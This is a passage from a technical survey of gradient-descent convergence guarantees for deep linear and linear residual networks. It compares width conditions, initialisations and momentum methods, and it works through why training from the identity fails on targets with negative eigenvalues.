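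These widths are sufficient, but there is no evidence that momentum needs them. Wang and colleagues' experiment used 100 layers of only 50 units, with 20 inputs, 20 outputs and five Gaussian examples. For such data κ is typically between 5 and 10, so κ⁵ alone is in the thousands. Heavy-ball momentum still trained the network faster than plain gradient descent when both started from the same orthogonal weights and used the same step size.

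Unlike the heavy-ball method, Nesterov's method computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead in the direction of travel. Liu and colleagues' width condition for this method includes κ⁵, where κ is the ratio of their bounds on the eigenvalues of P(0). This ratio is (1.2/0.8)⁴, or about 5, times the condition number of the data, so κ⁵ contains another factor of about 3,300. For residual networks, they obtain the same √κ rate with a width that does not depend on L.

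The main terms of the four guarantees compare as follows, leaving out constants, logarithms and the factor 1 + ‖Φ‖².

| Result | Algorithm | Starting weights | Sufficient width | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Hu | gradient descent | Gaussian | L r κ³ k | κ |
| Hu and colleagues | gradient descent | orthogonal | r̃ κ² k | κ |
| Wang and colleagues | heavy-ball | orthogonal | r̃ κ⁵ k | √κ |
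| Liu and colleagues | Nesterov | Gaussian | L r κ⁵ k | √κ |

The extra width is avoidable for products of two matrices. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Acceleration of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient for Rectangular Matrix Factorization*, start one factor at a large random value and the other at zero. The large factor barely changes relative to its size, so the problem stays close to linear regression in the other factor. Their proof thus uses the scale of the starting weights where the other proofs use width.

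With a suitable orthogonal version of this initialisation, Nesterov's method reaches the rate $1-1/(2\sqrt\kappa)$ at any width no smaller than the rank of the label matrix, if the linear map that generates the labels is well conditioned. Without the orthogonalisation, the bound at nearly the same width is on the order of κ steps, which is no better than for plain gradient descent. The bound improves on plain gradient descent again if the width is slightly larger than the number of outputs.

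Extra width can still reduce the number of steps needed. For factorising a matrix of rank s with a network of width m, the bound on the number of steps contains the factor m/(m − s + 1). When s = 10, this factor falls from 10 at width 10 to about 1.8 at width 20.

Accelerated rates also exist for nonlinear networks, but the required width again depends on the number of examples, n. *Provable Accelerated Convergence of Nesterov's Momentum for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) obtains a rate of the same √κ form with a width of order n⁴d², where n⁴ is already a trillion for 1,000 examples.

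## Gradient descent on linear residual networks

Zou and colleagues study the linear residual network $f(x) = B(I+W_L)\cdots(I+W_1)A\,x$, in which the input matrix A and the output matrix B stay fixed. The hidden weights all start at zero, so every hidden layer starts as the identity, the simplest orthogonal matrix. They prove that gradient descent from this start reaches the global minimum on any data set. The required width m does not grow with depth, but it must be at least as large as d and k.

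For linear networks, the residual form is only a change of coordinates. A residual layer with weights $W_l$ is the same as an ordinary layer with weights $M_l = I+W_l$, and the loss has the same gradient with respect to either matrix. Gradient descent on $W_l$ starting from zero therefore produces the same sequence of networks as gradient descent on $M_l$ starting from the identity, so a theorem about the first also applies to the second.

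### A region without bad critical points

In *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, Hardt and Ma (2016) studied the square case, where inputs, outputs and hidden layers all have d dimensions and A = B = I. The labels are y = Rx plus noise for some d by d matrix R, and the loss f is the expected squared error. They proved that for any τ < 1, every critical point where all the $W_l$ have spectral norm at most τ is a global minimum.

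If W has norm less than 1, then Wx is shorter than x for every nonzero x and cannot cancel it, so I + W is invertible. The gradient for a layer is the error multiplied by such matrices and by the input covariance Σ, the average of $xx^\top$. If Σ is also invertible, the gradient can vanish only when the error does. The bound of 1 is sharp, because if two layers have W = −I, both map every input to zero and all the gradients vanish. In a standard network this saddle is at the origin, while in the residual form it is at distance 1 from the point where training starts.

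A region without bad critical points can still contain very flat places. Hardt and Ma also bound the gradient from below throughout the region:

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 \;\ge\; 4L\,(1-\tau)^{2L-2}\,\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)\,(f-f^*) .$$

This is a PL inequality, but its constant can be tiny. For L = 100, the factor $(1-\tau)^{2L-2}$ is about 10⁻⁹ when τ = 0.1 and 0.37 when τ = 0.005. To keep the factor from shrinking with depth, τ has to be of order 1/L.

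A region this small contains a solution if R has a positive determinant and the network is deep enough. Hardt and Ma construct a global minimum at which every $W_l$ has norm at most $(4\pi + 3\gamma)/L$, where $\gamma$ is the largest value of $|\log \sigma|$ over the singular values $\sigma$ of R. Intuitively, each layer applies a 1/L share of the transformation. For example, 100 layers can double the length of every vector if each layer multiplies it by $2^{1/100}$, which takes a $W_l$ of norm about 0.007. They can rotate the plane by 180 degrees if each layer rotates it by 1.8 degrees, which takes a $W_l$ of norm about 0.03.

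The network cannot represent a map with a negative determinant within the region, because each I + W there has a positive determinant, and so does any product of them. Hardt and Ma handle such maps by adding an input coordinate whose label is the negative of its value, which flips the sign of the determinant that the network has to match.

They point out that the gradient bound doesn't guarantee that gradient descent stays in the region. One example, as in Shamir's lower bound, has one unit per layer, the input 1 and the label −1. Starting from zero, gradient descent with small steps lowers all the weights together towards the saddle where they all equal −1. The PL inequality holds throughout the region, but training leaves the region and fails.

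### Bounds on the gradient

Zou and colleagues start with a similar gradient bound for their wider network and then prove that training never leaves the region where the bound holds. They set the region's radius to 0.5/L.

Let E be the error $B(I+W_L)\cdots(I+W_1)AX-Y$. Write U for the product of the hidden layers above layer l, and V for the product of those below it. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_{W_l}F = U^\top\,B^\top E X^\top A^\top\,V^\top .$$

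One can bound its size by working from the outside in.

**The hidden layers.** If $\|W_l\|\le 0.5/L$, the triangle inequality gives, for every vector v,

$$\Big(1-\frac{0.5}{L}\Big)\|v\| \;\le\; \|(I+W_l)v\| \;\le\; \Big(1+\frac{0.5}{L}\Big)\|v\| .$$

All singular values of I + W_l lie between $1-0.5/L$ and $1+0.5/L$. U and V together contain L − 1 such layers, so multiplying a matrix by both changes its squared Frobenius norm by a factor between $(1-0.5/L)^{2L-2}$ and $(1+0.5/L)^{2L-2}$.

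These bounds lie between 1/e and e at any depth. For the lower one, use the inequality −ln(1 − x) ≤ x/(1 − x) with x = 0.5/L. The right side is then 1/(2L − 1), so

$$-\ln\Big(1-\frac{0.5}{L}\Big)^{2L-2} \;\le\; \frac{2L-2}{2L-1} \;<\; 1 .$$

The upper bound follows from ln(1 + x) ≤ x. At L = 100 the two factors are 0.371 and 2.68, already close to 1/e and e.

**The input and output layers.** Define

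$$p=\sigma_{\min}(A)\,\sigma_{\min}(B),\qquad q=\|A\|\,\|B\| .$$

Because m is at least d and k, the matrices A and $B^\top$ have at least as many rows as columns. If their columns are linearly independent, neither matrix sends a non-zero vector to zero, and p is positive. Multiplying $EX^\top$ by $B^\top$ on the left and $A^\top$ on the right then scales its Frobenius norm by a factor between p and q.

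The reduction to rank $r$ already gave the lower bound $\|EX^\top\|_F^2\ge 2\sigma_r(X)^2(F-F^*)$. It also gives the upper bound $\|EX^\top\|_F^2\le 2\|X\|^2(F-F^*)$, because on the reduced data $EX^\top=\bar E\bar X^\top$ and $\|\bar E\|_F^2=2(F-F^*)$.

Putting the three steps together gives, for each layer,

$$\frac2e\,p^2\sigma_r(X)^2\,(F-F^*) \;\le\; \|\nabla_{W_l}F\|_F^2 \;\le\; 2e\,q^2\|X\|^2\,(F-F^*) .$$

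Summing the lower bounds over all L layers gives the PL inequality with constant $Lp^2\sigma_r(X)^2/e$. Hardt and Ma's constant depends on the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is zero when features are redundant. This constant instead depends on $\sigma_r(X)$, the smallest *non-zero* singular value of X, so the bound holds for every data set.

The upper bound is just as important. It contains the gap F − F* and not the loss F, so the gradients die away as training converges, even if the labels contradict each other and F itself stays large. (Minibatch gradients don't have this property, which is why stochastic training needs a separate analysis.)

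### Smoothness and the theorem

A PL inequality gives a linear rate only if the loss doesn't curve upwards too sharply. The smoothness lemma of Zou and colleagues says that for any two sets of weights W and $\tilde W$ whose matrices all have Frobenius norm at most 0.5/L,

$$\begin{aligned}
F(\tilde W)\;\le\;& F(W)+\sum_{l}\langle\nabla_{W_l}F(W),\,\tilde W_l-W_l\rangle\\
&+L\,q\|X\|\Big(\sqrt{2e\,F(W)}+\tfrac e2\,q\|X\|\Big)\sum_l\|\tilde W_l-W_l\|_F^2 .
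\end{aligned}$$

The square-root term in the large bracket arises because moving two layers at once changes the output by an amount that the gradient doesn't predict, and this change is multiplied by the current error. The other term is the squared change in the output, which would be there even in linear regression. The factor L appears because the bound first involves the square of the total movement $\sum_l\|\tilde W_l-W_l\|_F$, and the square of a sum of L numbers is at most L times the sum of their squares.

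The theorem then needs one condition on A and B, which is

$$\frac{p^2}{q} \;\ge\; C\,\frac{\|X\|\,\sqrt{F(0)-F^*}}{\sigma_r(X)^2} .$$

The proof uses $C = 4\sqrt{2e^3}$, or about 25. If the condition holds and the step size satisfies

$$\eta \;\le\; \frac{C_1}{L\,q\|X\|\,\big(\sqrt{F(0)}+q\|X\|\big)}$$

for a suitable constant $C_1$, then at every step t

$$F(t)-F^* \;\le\; \Big(1-\frac{\eta L\,p^2\sigma_r(X)^2}{e}\Big)^t\,\big(F(0)-F^*\big) .$$

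This statement is deterministic. It holds for any fixed A and B that meet the condition, and the width appears only through A and B.

One can simplify the step size. The part of the error that no linear map can remove is orthogonal to the rows of X, so it drops out of the smoothness calculation, and F − F* can replace F under the square root. The condition on A and B already makes $\sqrt{F(0)-F^*}$ less than about $q\|X\|/25$. The step size is then just a constant over $Lq^2\|X\|^2$, and with the constants from the proof, gradient descent gets within ε of the minimum in about

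$$8\,(q/p)^2\,\kappa\,\log\frac{F(0)-F^*}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. The number of steps doesn't depend on the depth, and it is proportional to κ, as in linear regression.

### Why training stays in the region

The proof is an induction on two statements. At step t,

1. every $W_l(t)$ has Frobenius norm at most 0.5/L, and
2. the gap F(t) − F* has shrunk at the promised rate.

Both are true at the start, when all the $W_l$ are zero. Suppose they hold at every step before t. Let $\rho=\eta Lp^2\sigma_r(X)^2/e$ be the fraction by which the gap shrinks per step. A layer's distance from zero is at most the total length of its steps, so the upper bound on the gradient gives

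$$\begin{aligned}
\|W_l(t)\|_F &\le \eta\sum_{s<t}\|\nabla_{W_l}F(s)\|_F\\
&\le \eta\,\sqrt{2e}\;q\|X\|\,\sqrt{F(0)-F^*}\;\sum_{s<t}(1-\rho)^{s/2} .
\end{aligned}$$

Since √(1 − ρ) is at most 1 − ρ/2, the geometric series adds up to at most 2/ρ. The step size cancels, leaving

$$\|W_l(t)\|_F \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{8e^3}}{L}\cdot\frac{q\,\|X\|\,\sqrt{F(0)-F^*}}{p^2\,\sigma_r(X)^2} .$$

The condition on A and B says exactly that the right side is at most 0.5/L, which proves the first statement at step t.

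The weights at steps t − 1 and t both lie in the region, so the smoothness lemma applies to the step between them. With the allowed step size, the quadratic term cancels at most half of the first-order decrease, so the loss falls by at least $\tfrac\eta2\sum_l\|\nabla_{W_l}F\|_F^2$. By the PL inequality, this is at least ρ times the gap, which proves the second statement.

The depth cancels in the comparison with 0.5/L. A deeper network has a smaller safe region because small changes in its layers multiply together, but each layer also needs to change less, and both quantities are proportional to 1/L. In Du and Hu's proof for Gaussian weights, one factor of L remained because their bound on products of middle layers grows with depth. Here all the products start at the identity, so the proof doesn't have to control any randomness in the middle layers.

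The theorem's condition is stricter than necessary for a network with one unit per layer. Let the input be 1, the label y, and the product of A and B a positive number c, so the output is $c\prod_l(1+w_l)$ and starts at c. Then p = q = c and κ = 1, and the condition holds only if y is within about 6% of c. But the region contains exact fits for labels from about 0.61c to 1.65c, and gradient flow would reach any of them without leaving the region because all the weights change by the same amount. The constant 25 is therefore about ten times larger than necessary in this example. The initial output does still need to be fairly close to the label, since some labels, such as the label −1 discussed earlier, are impossible to reach from this start.

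Bounding the path is also the hard part in newer work. Zhang and Peyré study deep linear residual networks in which each residual is a product of two trained matrices, divided by the depth L. If each residual matrix stays below c/L in norm throughout training, for some constant c, they show that gradient flow converges at a linear rate that doesn't deteriorate with depth. The rate contains the factor $(1-c/L)^{2L-2}$, which tends to $e^{-2c}$ as L grows. Their conservation laws keep every layer well conditioned, but products of well-conditioned layers can still become singular. They therefore have to assume the bound that the induction above proves for c = 0.5. Beyond this assumption, they need no condition on the initial loss.

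### Gaussian input and output layers

To make p²/q large compared with the initial error, Zou and colleagues draw all entries of A and B independently from the standard Gaussian distribution. An m by d Gaussian matrix has singular values between √m − √d − s and √m + √d + s, except with probability at most $2e^{-s^2/2}$. If m is a large enough multiple of d + k + log(1/δ), all singular values of A and B lie between 0.9√m and 1.1√m with high probability. Then p is at least 0.81m, q is at most 1.21m, and p²/q is at least about 0.54m.

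The initial error also grows with the width, but more slowly. On average, the squared length of BAx is km times that of x. With high probability, and with labels no larger than a constant times the inputs,

$$\sqrt{F(0)-F^*} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{k\,m\,\log(n/\delta)}\;\|X\|_F ,$$

where the logarithm comes from treating the examples one at a time. Insert this into the condition and use $\|X\|_F\le\sqrt r\,\|X\|$:

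$$m \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\|X\|\,\|X\|_F}{\sigma_r(X)^2}\,\sqrt{k\,m\,\log(n/\delta)}
\quad\Longleftarrow\quad \sqrt m \;\gtrsim\; \kappa\,\sqrt{k\,r\,\log(n/\delta)} .$$

Squaring gives the corollary that a width of order $k\,r\,\kappa^2\log(n/\delta)$ suffices, provided it is also at least of order d + k + log(1/δ). Gradient descent then needs on the order of κ·log(1/ε) steps. A larger width helps satisfy the condition because the left side grows like m and the right side only like √m. Each hidden layer moves a distance of order $1/(L\sqrt m)$ by the bound on the path length, so very wide networks again train in the lazy regime.

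Unit variance makes the initial outputs about √(km) times as long as the inputs. Using variance 1/m for A and 1/k for B instead would preserve the inputs' lengths on average. Both sides of the condition would then shrink by a factor of √(km), so the sufficient width would have the same order. With unit variance, though, the starting loss grows with the width, which adds about κ·log(km) to the number of steps, a term Zou and colleagues omit from their κ·log(1/ε).

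### Comparing the widths

For k = r = 10, κ = 10 and L = 100, the guarantees for Gaussian, orthogonal and identity hidden layers require the following widths. These widths leave out constants, logarithms and the size of Φ.

| Result | Hidden layers at the start | Layers trained | Order of the width | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Hu | Gaussian | all | L r κ³ k | 10⁷ |
| Hu and colleagues | orthogonal | all | r̃ κ² k | at most 10⁴ |
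| Zou and colleagues | identity | hidden only | r κ² k | 10⁴ |

A factor of κ = 10 in the thousandfold difference between the Gaussian and identity starts comes only from the method of proof, as shown earlier. The remaining factor of L = 100 reflects a real disadvantage of Gaussian weights.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the improvement may partly explain why deep residual networks work well in practice. The comparison gives this only limited support, because a linear residual network trains exactly like a standard one that starts at the identity. The theorem therefore supports the choice of starting point rather than the use of shortcut connections. Hu and colleagues get a width requirement of the same order for standard networks with random orthogonal weights, and they train every layer.

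All three widths are sufficient, but nobody has shown that any of them is the smallest possible. The omitted constants are large. With the constants from Zou and colleagues' proof, the width is about 13,000·krκ²·log(3n/δ), which in this example is more than 100 million units before multiplying by the logarithm. Their theorem also shows that a width of krκ² is not necessary for every choice of outer layers, because d + k units are enough with a suitable deterministic A and B.

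### What fixing the outer layers gives up

In practice, people train the first and last layers along with the rest. The proof doesn't cover that case because it needs p and q to keep their initial values. If A and B were also trained, one would have to show that their smallest singular values stay bounded away from zero. Du and Hu's induction provides this kind of control for Gaussian layers.

Training the output layer can also remove the need for extra width. *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks* (Wu, Wang and Ma, 2019) initializes the output layer B at zero and all other layers at the identity, then trains every layer. B has to be trained because the network outputs zero whenever B is zero. With this method, a width equal to the input dimension is enough for global convergence, whatever linear map the network has to learn.

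Their argument doesn't confine the weights to a small region. Count the output layer as layer L, and write $M_1,\dots,M_L$ for the full weight matrices. Gradient flow leaves each difference $M_{l+1}^\top M_{l+1}-M_lM_l^\top$ unchanged. At the start, this difference is zero between neighbouring identity layers and −I at the output layer. Substituting one relation into the next gives

$$(M_{L-1}\cdots M_1)(M_{L-1}\cdots M_1)^\top=(I+M_L^\top M_L)^{L-1} .$$

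The eigenvalues of the right side are at least 1, so the layers below the output never shrink a signal. The gradient of the output layer alone is then at least as large as the gradient of linear regression. For whitened data with F* = 0, the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-2t}$. The same argument, combined with the reduction to rank r, shows that the gap falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\sigma_r(X)^2t}$ on any data set.

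With finite steps, the conserved differences drift, and keeping the drift small requires a small step size and therefore many steps. Wu and colleagues prove convergence for the whitened problem in order L³·log(1/ε) steps, whereas Zou and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on L. For L = 100 and a target map with Frobenius norm 1, the largest step size that Wu and colleagues' theorem allows is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Their experiments suggest that this is far smaller than necessary. When they tuned the step size separately for each depth, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to L for random Gaussian targets and to √L for the target −I.

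### Residual and standard networks side by side

Zou and colleagues also compared linear residual networks with standard linear networks experimentally. They used 1,000 Gaussian inputs in 10 dimensions, with labels equal to −x plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. Because of the noise, no linear map fits the labels exactly, and the minimum loss F* is about 50. Both kinds of network had random input and output layers that stayed fixed during training. The hidden layers started at the identity in the residual networks and with Gaussian weights in the standard ones, so the experiment isolates the effect of hidden-layer initialization.

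The experiments covered several depths at widths 40 and 200. The residual networks converged at about the same speed at every depth, so the plots show only the deepest ones, with 20 layers at width 40 and 100 layers at width 200. The standard networks converged more slowly as depth increased.

This agrees with the theory's prediction about depth, but it doesn't test the dependence on conditioning, because κ is only about 1.5 for data like these. The comparison also left out orthogonal starting weights, for which the theory predicts no slowdown in standard networks either. The widths were well below what the corollary requires. krκ² is about 220 units even without the corollary's constant and logarithm, but the residual networks trained with 40.

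## How the input and output layers decide success or failure

The residual networks in that comparison all had random input and output layers. On the same data, gradient descent fails if the input layer copies the inputs into the first few hidden units and the output layer reads those same units. Making the network wider doesn't help, but having the output layer read different units does.

### Starting every layer at the identity

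Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, studied gradient descent in Hardt and Ma's square case, where A = B = I, with whitened data. With $M_l=I+W_l$ as before, the gap to the minimum is

$$F-F^*=\tfrac12\,\|M_L\cdots M_1-\Phi\|_F^2 ,$$

and every $M_l$ starts at the identity.

Gradient descent converges from this starting point if the initial gap is below a small constant. With the best choice of the proof's free parameter, this condition requires Φ to be within a Frobenius distance of about 0.037 of the identity. The general theorem of Zou and colleagues allows a distance of about 0.056 in the same setting.

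Bartlett and colleagues also prove convergence for every symmetric positive definite Φ, however far from the identity, if the depth is at least a constant times log(‖Φ‖/γ). Here γ < 1 is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of Φ.

This second proof rests on a symmetry. Suppose all layers equal the same symmetric matrix M, and M commutes with Φ, as it does at the start. By the gradient formula, every layer then has the same gradient, $M^{L-1}(M^L-\Phi)$, which is again symmetric and commutes with Φ. So the layers remain equal forever, and each eigenvalue can be followed separately. If λ is an eigenvalue of Φ and s is the eigenvalue of M for the same eigenvector, then

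$$s(t+1)=s(t)-\eta\,s(t)^{L-1}\big(s(t)^L-\lambda\big).$$

For positive λ and a step size of at most $1/(L(1+\|\Phi\|^2))$, s moves from 1 towards $\lambda^{1/L}$ without overshooting. Each step multiplies the remaining distance by at most 1 − ηLγ², so at the largest allowed step size the number of steps is of order $(1+\|\Phi\|^2)/\gamma^2$ times a logarithm. Targets with eigenvalues near zero are slow to learn because the network's signal in those directions must shrink to nearly zero, and the gradient shrinks with it.

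### Why the target −1 fails

If λ is negative, the same update lowers s for as long as s is positive. Take the earlier example with input 1, label −1 and one unit per layer. The output $\theta=s^L$ starts at 1, and in the limit of small steps it follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-L\,|\theta|^{2-2/L}\,(\theta-\Phi),\qquad \Phi=-1 .$$

The output moves towards −1, but its speed drops to zero as the output approaches zero. With ten layers, the output falls to 0.1 after about 0.5 units of time, to 0.01 after 4.6 and to 0.001 after 31. The loss, $(\theta+1)^2/2$, falls from 2 to 0.605, 0.510 and 0.501 at those times and never gets below 1/2. A plot of the loss would look like successful training that has levelled off.

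Bartlett and colleagues prove this for every symmetric Φ with a negative eigenvalue −λ. If L is even, the gap is at least λ²/2 at every step, for any step size, because $s^L$ cannot be negative. Adding a penalty on each layer's distance from the identity or projecting each layer back onto a ball around the identity after every step doesn't change this, because both modifications keep the layers equal.

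When the number of layers L is odd, a large step can move the weights past zero. With three layers, a target of −1 and a step size of 0.6, the first step takes all the weights from 1 to −0.2, and they then converge to −1. Small steps never cross zero, and projecting each layer to within distance 1 of the identity also prevents the crossing.

Gradient descent from the identity can also fail when the target has a positive determinant. In the plane, the target −I has determinant 1, and it is the product of the 100 small rotations described earlier, which lie inside Hardt and Ma's region. Nothing in the starting weights or the target distinguishes clockwise from anticlockwise. Gradient descent keeps every layer symmetric, so it cannot reach these rotations, because a rotation by 1.8 degrees is not a symmetric matrix.

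Gradient flow learns every rotation of the plane except the one by 180 degrees. A complex number can represent a rotation, possibly combined with scaling, and its conjugate then represents the transposed matrix. The layers again stay equal, and the equation for θ holds unchanged with a complex Φ, so the product of the layers moves in a straight line from 1 to Φ. This line passes through zero only for a rotation by 180 degrees, which is why that rotation is the exception.

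Gradient flow takes a long time to reach rotations close to 180 degrees, though. With ten layers, the factor $|\theta|^{2-2/L}$ drops from 1 to about 1/80 on the way to a rotation by 170 degrees, and to about 1/5,000 for 179 degrees. The same calculation applies, one eigenvalue at a time, to any target that commutes with its transpose. For these targets, gradient flow from the identity reaches the minimum unless the target has a negative real eigenvalue.

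For targets without this property, the layers need not stay equal. Bartlett and colleagues give a modified algorithm for those that satisfy $u^\top\Phi u>\gamma$ for every unit vector u and some γ > 0. After each gradient step, the algorithm projects the product of the layers onto the set of matrices M that satisfy $u^\top Mu\ge\gamma$ for all unit u, then factors the result into L layers that each carry an equal share of the rotation and scaling. The number of steps it needs to converge is log(1/ε) times a polynomial in d, $\|\Phi\|_F$ and 1/γ.

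### Adding noise to the identity

The failure depends on exact symmetry, so a natural remedy is to perturb the starting weights. Bartlett and colleagues point out that if the start is still sufficiently close to the identity, gradient descent converges very slowly at best on these targets, because the weights after any fixed number of steps depend continuously on the starting weights.

Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt{Ld}$ to every entry of the identity layers. They prove that gradient flow converges, but still assume the initial loss is below a constant that depends on the data and the noise level. Their network has one output, a fixed vector v applied to the last hidden layer. Without noise, some assumption of this kind is unavoidable,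 because training from the identity reduces to the example with target −1 when the inputs are whitened, v has length 1, and the best linear map is −v.

In practice, minibatches also disturb the symmetry. In *IDInit*, which proposes identity-based starting weights for practical networks, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the failure arises mainly from using all the data at every step. The gradient of one example contains the matrix $xx^\top$ for that input, which generally doesn't commute with Φ, so the layers stop being symmetric. Momentum then accumulates the asymmetry.

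Their calculation covers two steps of a one-layer network, and in an experiment they find that the layers of a deeper network become unequal under SGD. This removes the reason for the failure that Bartlett and colleagues identified, but it doesn't prove convergence. With one unit per layer, minibatches don't remove that reason. Each layer's weight is then a single number, so every example gives all layers the same gradient, and the layers stay equal whichever examples the algorithm draws.

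### Why extra units stay idle

Width was the remedy for Gaussian weights, so one might add hidden units to the identity start. Suppose d = k. Let A copy the inputs into the first d of m hidden units and set the others to zero, and let B multiply the first d units of the last layer by a number c:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}I\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=c\,\begin{pmatrix}I&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

At the start, the gradient of every hidden layer is $B^\top EX^\top A^\top$, where E is the error. Only the top left d by d block of this gradient is non-zero. After one step, each layer therefore still maps the first d units to themselves and leaves the remaining m − d unchanged. Those extra units receive no signal and don't affect the output, so their gradients stay zero at every later step. The network trains exactly like one of width d, and it fails in the same way for targets with a negative eigenvalue. Minibatches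 don't activate the extra units either, because the gradient of each example has the same block structure.

The scale c is no help. In the condition on A and B from the convergence theorem of Zou and colleagues, the left side $p^2/q$ equals c. But the initial output is cX, so for large c the square root of the initial gap grows in proportion to c as well. For whitened inputs and the target −I, the condition reads

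$$c\;\ge\;4\sqrt{2e^3}\,(c+1)\sqrt{d/2},$$

which no c satisfies.

Nonlinear networks can have the same problem. Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar (2021) prove in *ZerO Initialization* that if a ReLU network starts from a zero-padded identity, the difference between each hidden matrix and the identity never has rank greater than the input dimension. When they trained a three-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the rank stayed at or below 784 however wide the network was. To fix this, they spread each input over all the hidden units with a Hadamard matrix, which has orthogonal columns and entries of 1 or −1. Pan and colleagues instead fill the extra units with more copies of the input. Either change lets the rank exceed the input dimension.

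In a linear network, training changes the hidden layers only on the subspace S of the m hidden dimensions spanned by the columns of A and the rows of B, which has dimension at most d + k. Each layer's gradient is $U^\top B^\top EX^\top A^\top V^\top$, where U and V are the products of the hidden layers above and below. If every $W_l$ maps S into itself and vanishes on everything orthogonal to S, then the columns and rows of this gradient lie in S, so the $W_l$ still have this property after the next step. They all start at zero, so they have it throughout training.

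A linear residual network with fixed outer layers whose hidden weights start at zero therefore trains exactly like some network of width at most d + k. This includes very wide networks with Gaussian outer layers. Their extra width matters only through its effect on A and B, which it makes large and nearly orthogonal to each other. The cosine of the angle between a column of A and a row of B is typically about 1/√m, or 0.01 at width m = 10,000. A direct construction can make this cosine zero with far fewer units.

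### Separate units for input and output

Zou and colleagues call their construction a modified identity transformation. It needs only d + k hidden units. The input layer writes to the first d, and the output layer reads the other k and multiplies them by a number α:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}I_d\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\alpha\,\begin{pmatrix}0&I_k\end{pmatrix},\qquad BA=0 .$$

The network's initial output is zero for every input. Its initial loss is $\tfrac12\|Y\|_F^2$, and the gap to the minimum is $\tfrac12\|\Phi X\|_F^2$, whatever α is. All singular values of A equal 1 and all those of B equal α, so $p^2/q=\alpha$. With the constant from the proof, the convergence condition becomes

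$$\alpha\;\ge\;4e^{3/2}\,\frac{\|X\|\,\|\Phi X\|_F}{\sigma_r(X)^2},\qquad 4e^{3/2}\approx17.9 .$$

The right side doesn't contain α, so for any data set, a large enough α satisfies the condition. Since $\|\Phi X\|_F\le\|X\|\,\|\Phi\|_F$, α ≥ 17.9·κ‖Φ‖_F is enough. The guarantee has no probability of failure. The width no longer depends on κ or r, and the data instead affect how large the scale factor α must be.

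The sign of the target also stops mattering. If we multiply all labels by an orthogonal matrix Q, we can absorb Q by rotating the k units that feed the output layer, which leaves A and the zero starting weights unchanged. Gradient descent on the new labels is then a rotated copy of gradient descent on the old ones, with the same loss at every step. In particular, −Φ is exactly as easy to learn as Φ. With the ordinary identity maps, however, the target I needs no training and −I is impossible to learn.

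A large α doesn't reduce the number of steps. Both the PL constant and the curvature of the loss grow like α², so the step size has to shrink like 1/α², and the two effects cancel. For large α, the proof's step size is close to $1/(eL\alpha^2\|X\|^2)$, and the gap shrinks by a fraction of about $1/(e^2\kappa)$ per step. Gradient descent therefore gets within ε of the minimum in about

$$7.4\,\kappa\,\log\frac{F(0)-F^*}{\varepsilon}$$

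steps, at any depth. Each hidden layer needs to move only a distance of order 1/(Lα), so a large α also keeps training in the lazy regime.

### The target −1 with two hidden units

In the earlier example with input 1 and label −1, ‖X‖, σ_r(X) and $\|\Phi X\|_F$ all equal 1, so with two hidden units and ten hidden layers the condition requires α ≥ 17.93. With α = 18, the proof's step size is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the loss is guaranteed to fall by at least about 13% per step. At that rate, about 50 steps reduce the loss a thousandfold.

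The actual run is faster. At the start, the gradient of every layer is non-zero only in the entry that leads from the first unit to the second. After one step, each layer is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-\eta\alpha&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the output is −ηLα², or about −0.35. The loss has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.21. The following steps shrink the error at nearly the same rate, and the loss falls a thousandfold in fewer than ten steps.

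The final network is close to one in which each layer adds −1/180 times the first unit to the second. The first unit stays at 1, and the second reaches −1/18 after ten layers. The output layer multiplies this by 18, so the network maps 1 to −1 even though no layer is close to zero.

### A zero output layer

Wu and colleagues initialize a trainable output layer to zero and the layers below it to the identity, which solves the same problem without extra units or a large scale factor.

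Two layers with one unit each and the target −1 show why this start avoids the saddle. Gradient flow leaves $w_1^2-w_2^2$ unchanged. If both weights start at 1, this difference is zero, and the weights move along the diagonal to the saddle at the origin. Wu and colleagues compare a start at (0.999, 1.001), which is nearly the identity, with their own start at (1, 0). The near-identity start has a difference of −0.004, and its path comes within 0.063 of the saddle. Their start has a difference of 1, so $w_1^2=1+w_2^2$. The first weight therefore never drops below 1, and the second only has to move from 0 to a negative value.

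By the same conservation law, the output takes about 7.7 units of time to reach −0.9 from the near-identity start and about 1.5 from the zero-output start. As the perturbation of the identity shrinks, the time from the near-identity start grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/(perturbation size). With three or more layers, the saddle is no longer strict and the delay is much longer.

The conservation laws give deeper networks the same protection, but only if the layers below the output transmit every input direction that the target uses. Zhang and Peyré give a counterexample with two layers, two inputs and two outputs. The target sends the second input to the second output, but the weights attached to both start at zero, and gradient descent never changes the network. Adding idle units to Wu and colleagues' initialization is harmless, however, because the d active units are already enough.

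For actual gradient descent, the L³·log(1/ε) bound of Wu and colleagues is very loose. In the example with target −1 and ten layers, their theorem allows a step size of about 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ and guarantees a thousandfold reduction of the loss in about 3.5 million steps. With separate input and output units, the corresponding guarantee is 50 steps. Most of this difference comes from the method of proof.

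Wu and colleagues trained six-layer networks toward the target −I from a near-identity start and a zero-output start, using a step size of 0.01 for both. The near-identity start added Gaussian noise of variance 1/(dL) to every entry. Only two of the five near-identity runs escaped the saddle within the allotted steps, while the zero-output start showed no plateau.

They also adapted the idea to nonlinear residual networks by initializing the final layer and the last matrix of each residual block to zero. This let them train a 10,000-layer network on 1,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a data set of clothing pictures. With the standard Xavier initialization, training already diverged at 2,000 layers.

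### Three choices on the same data

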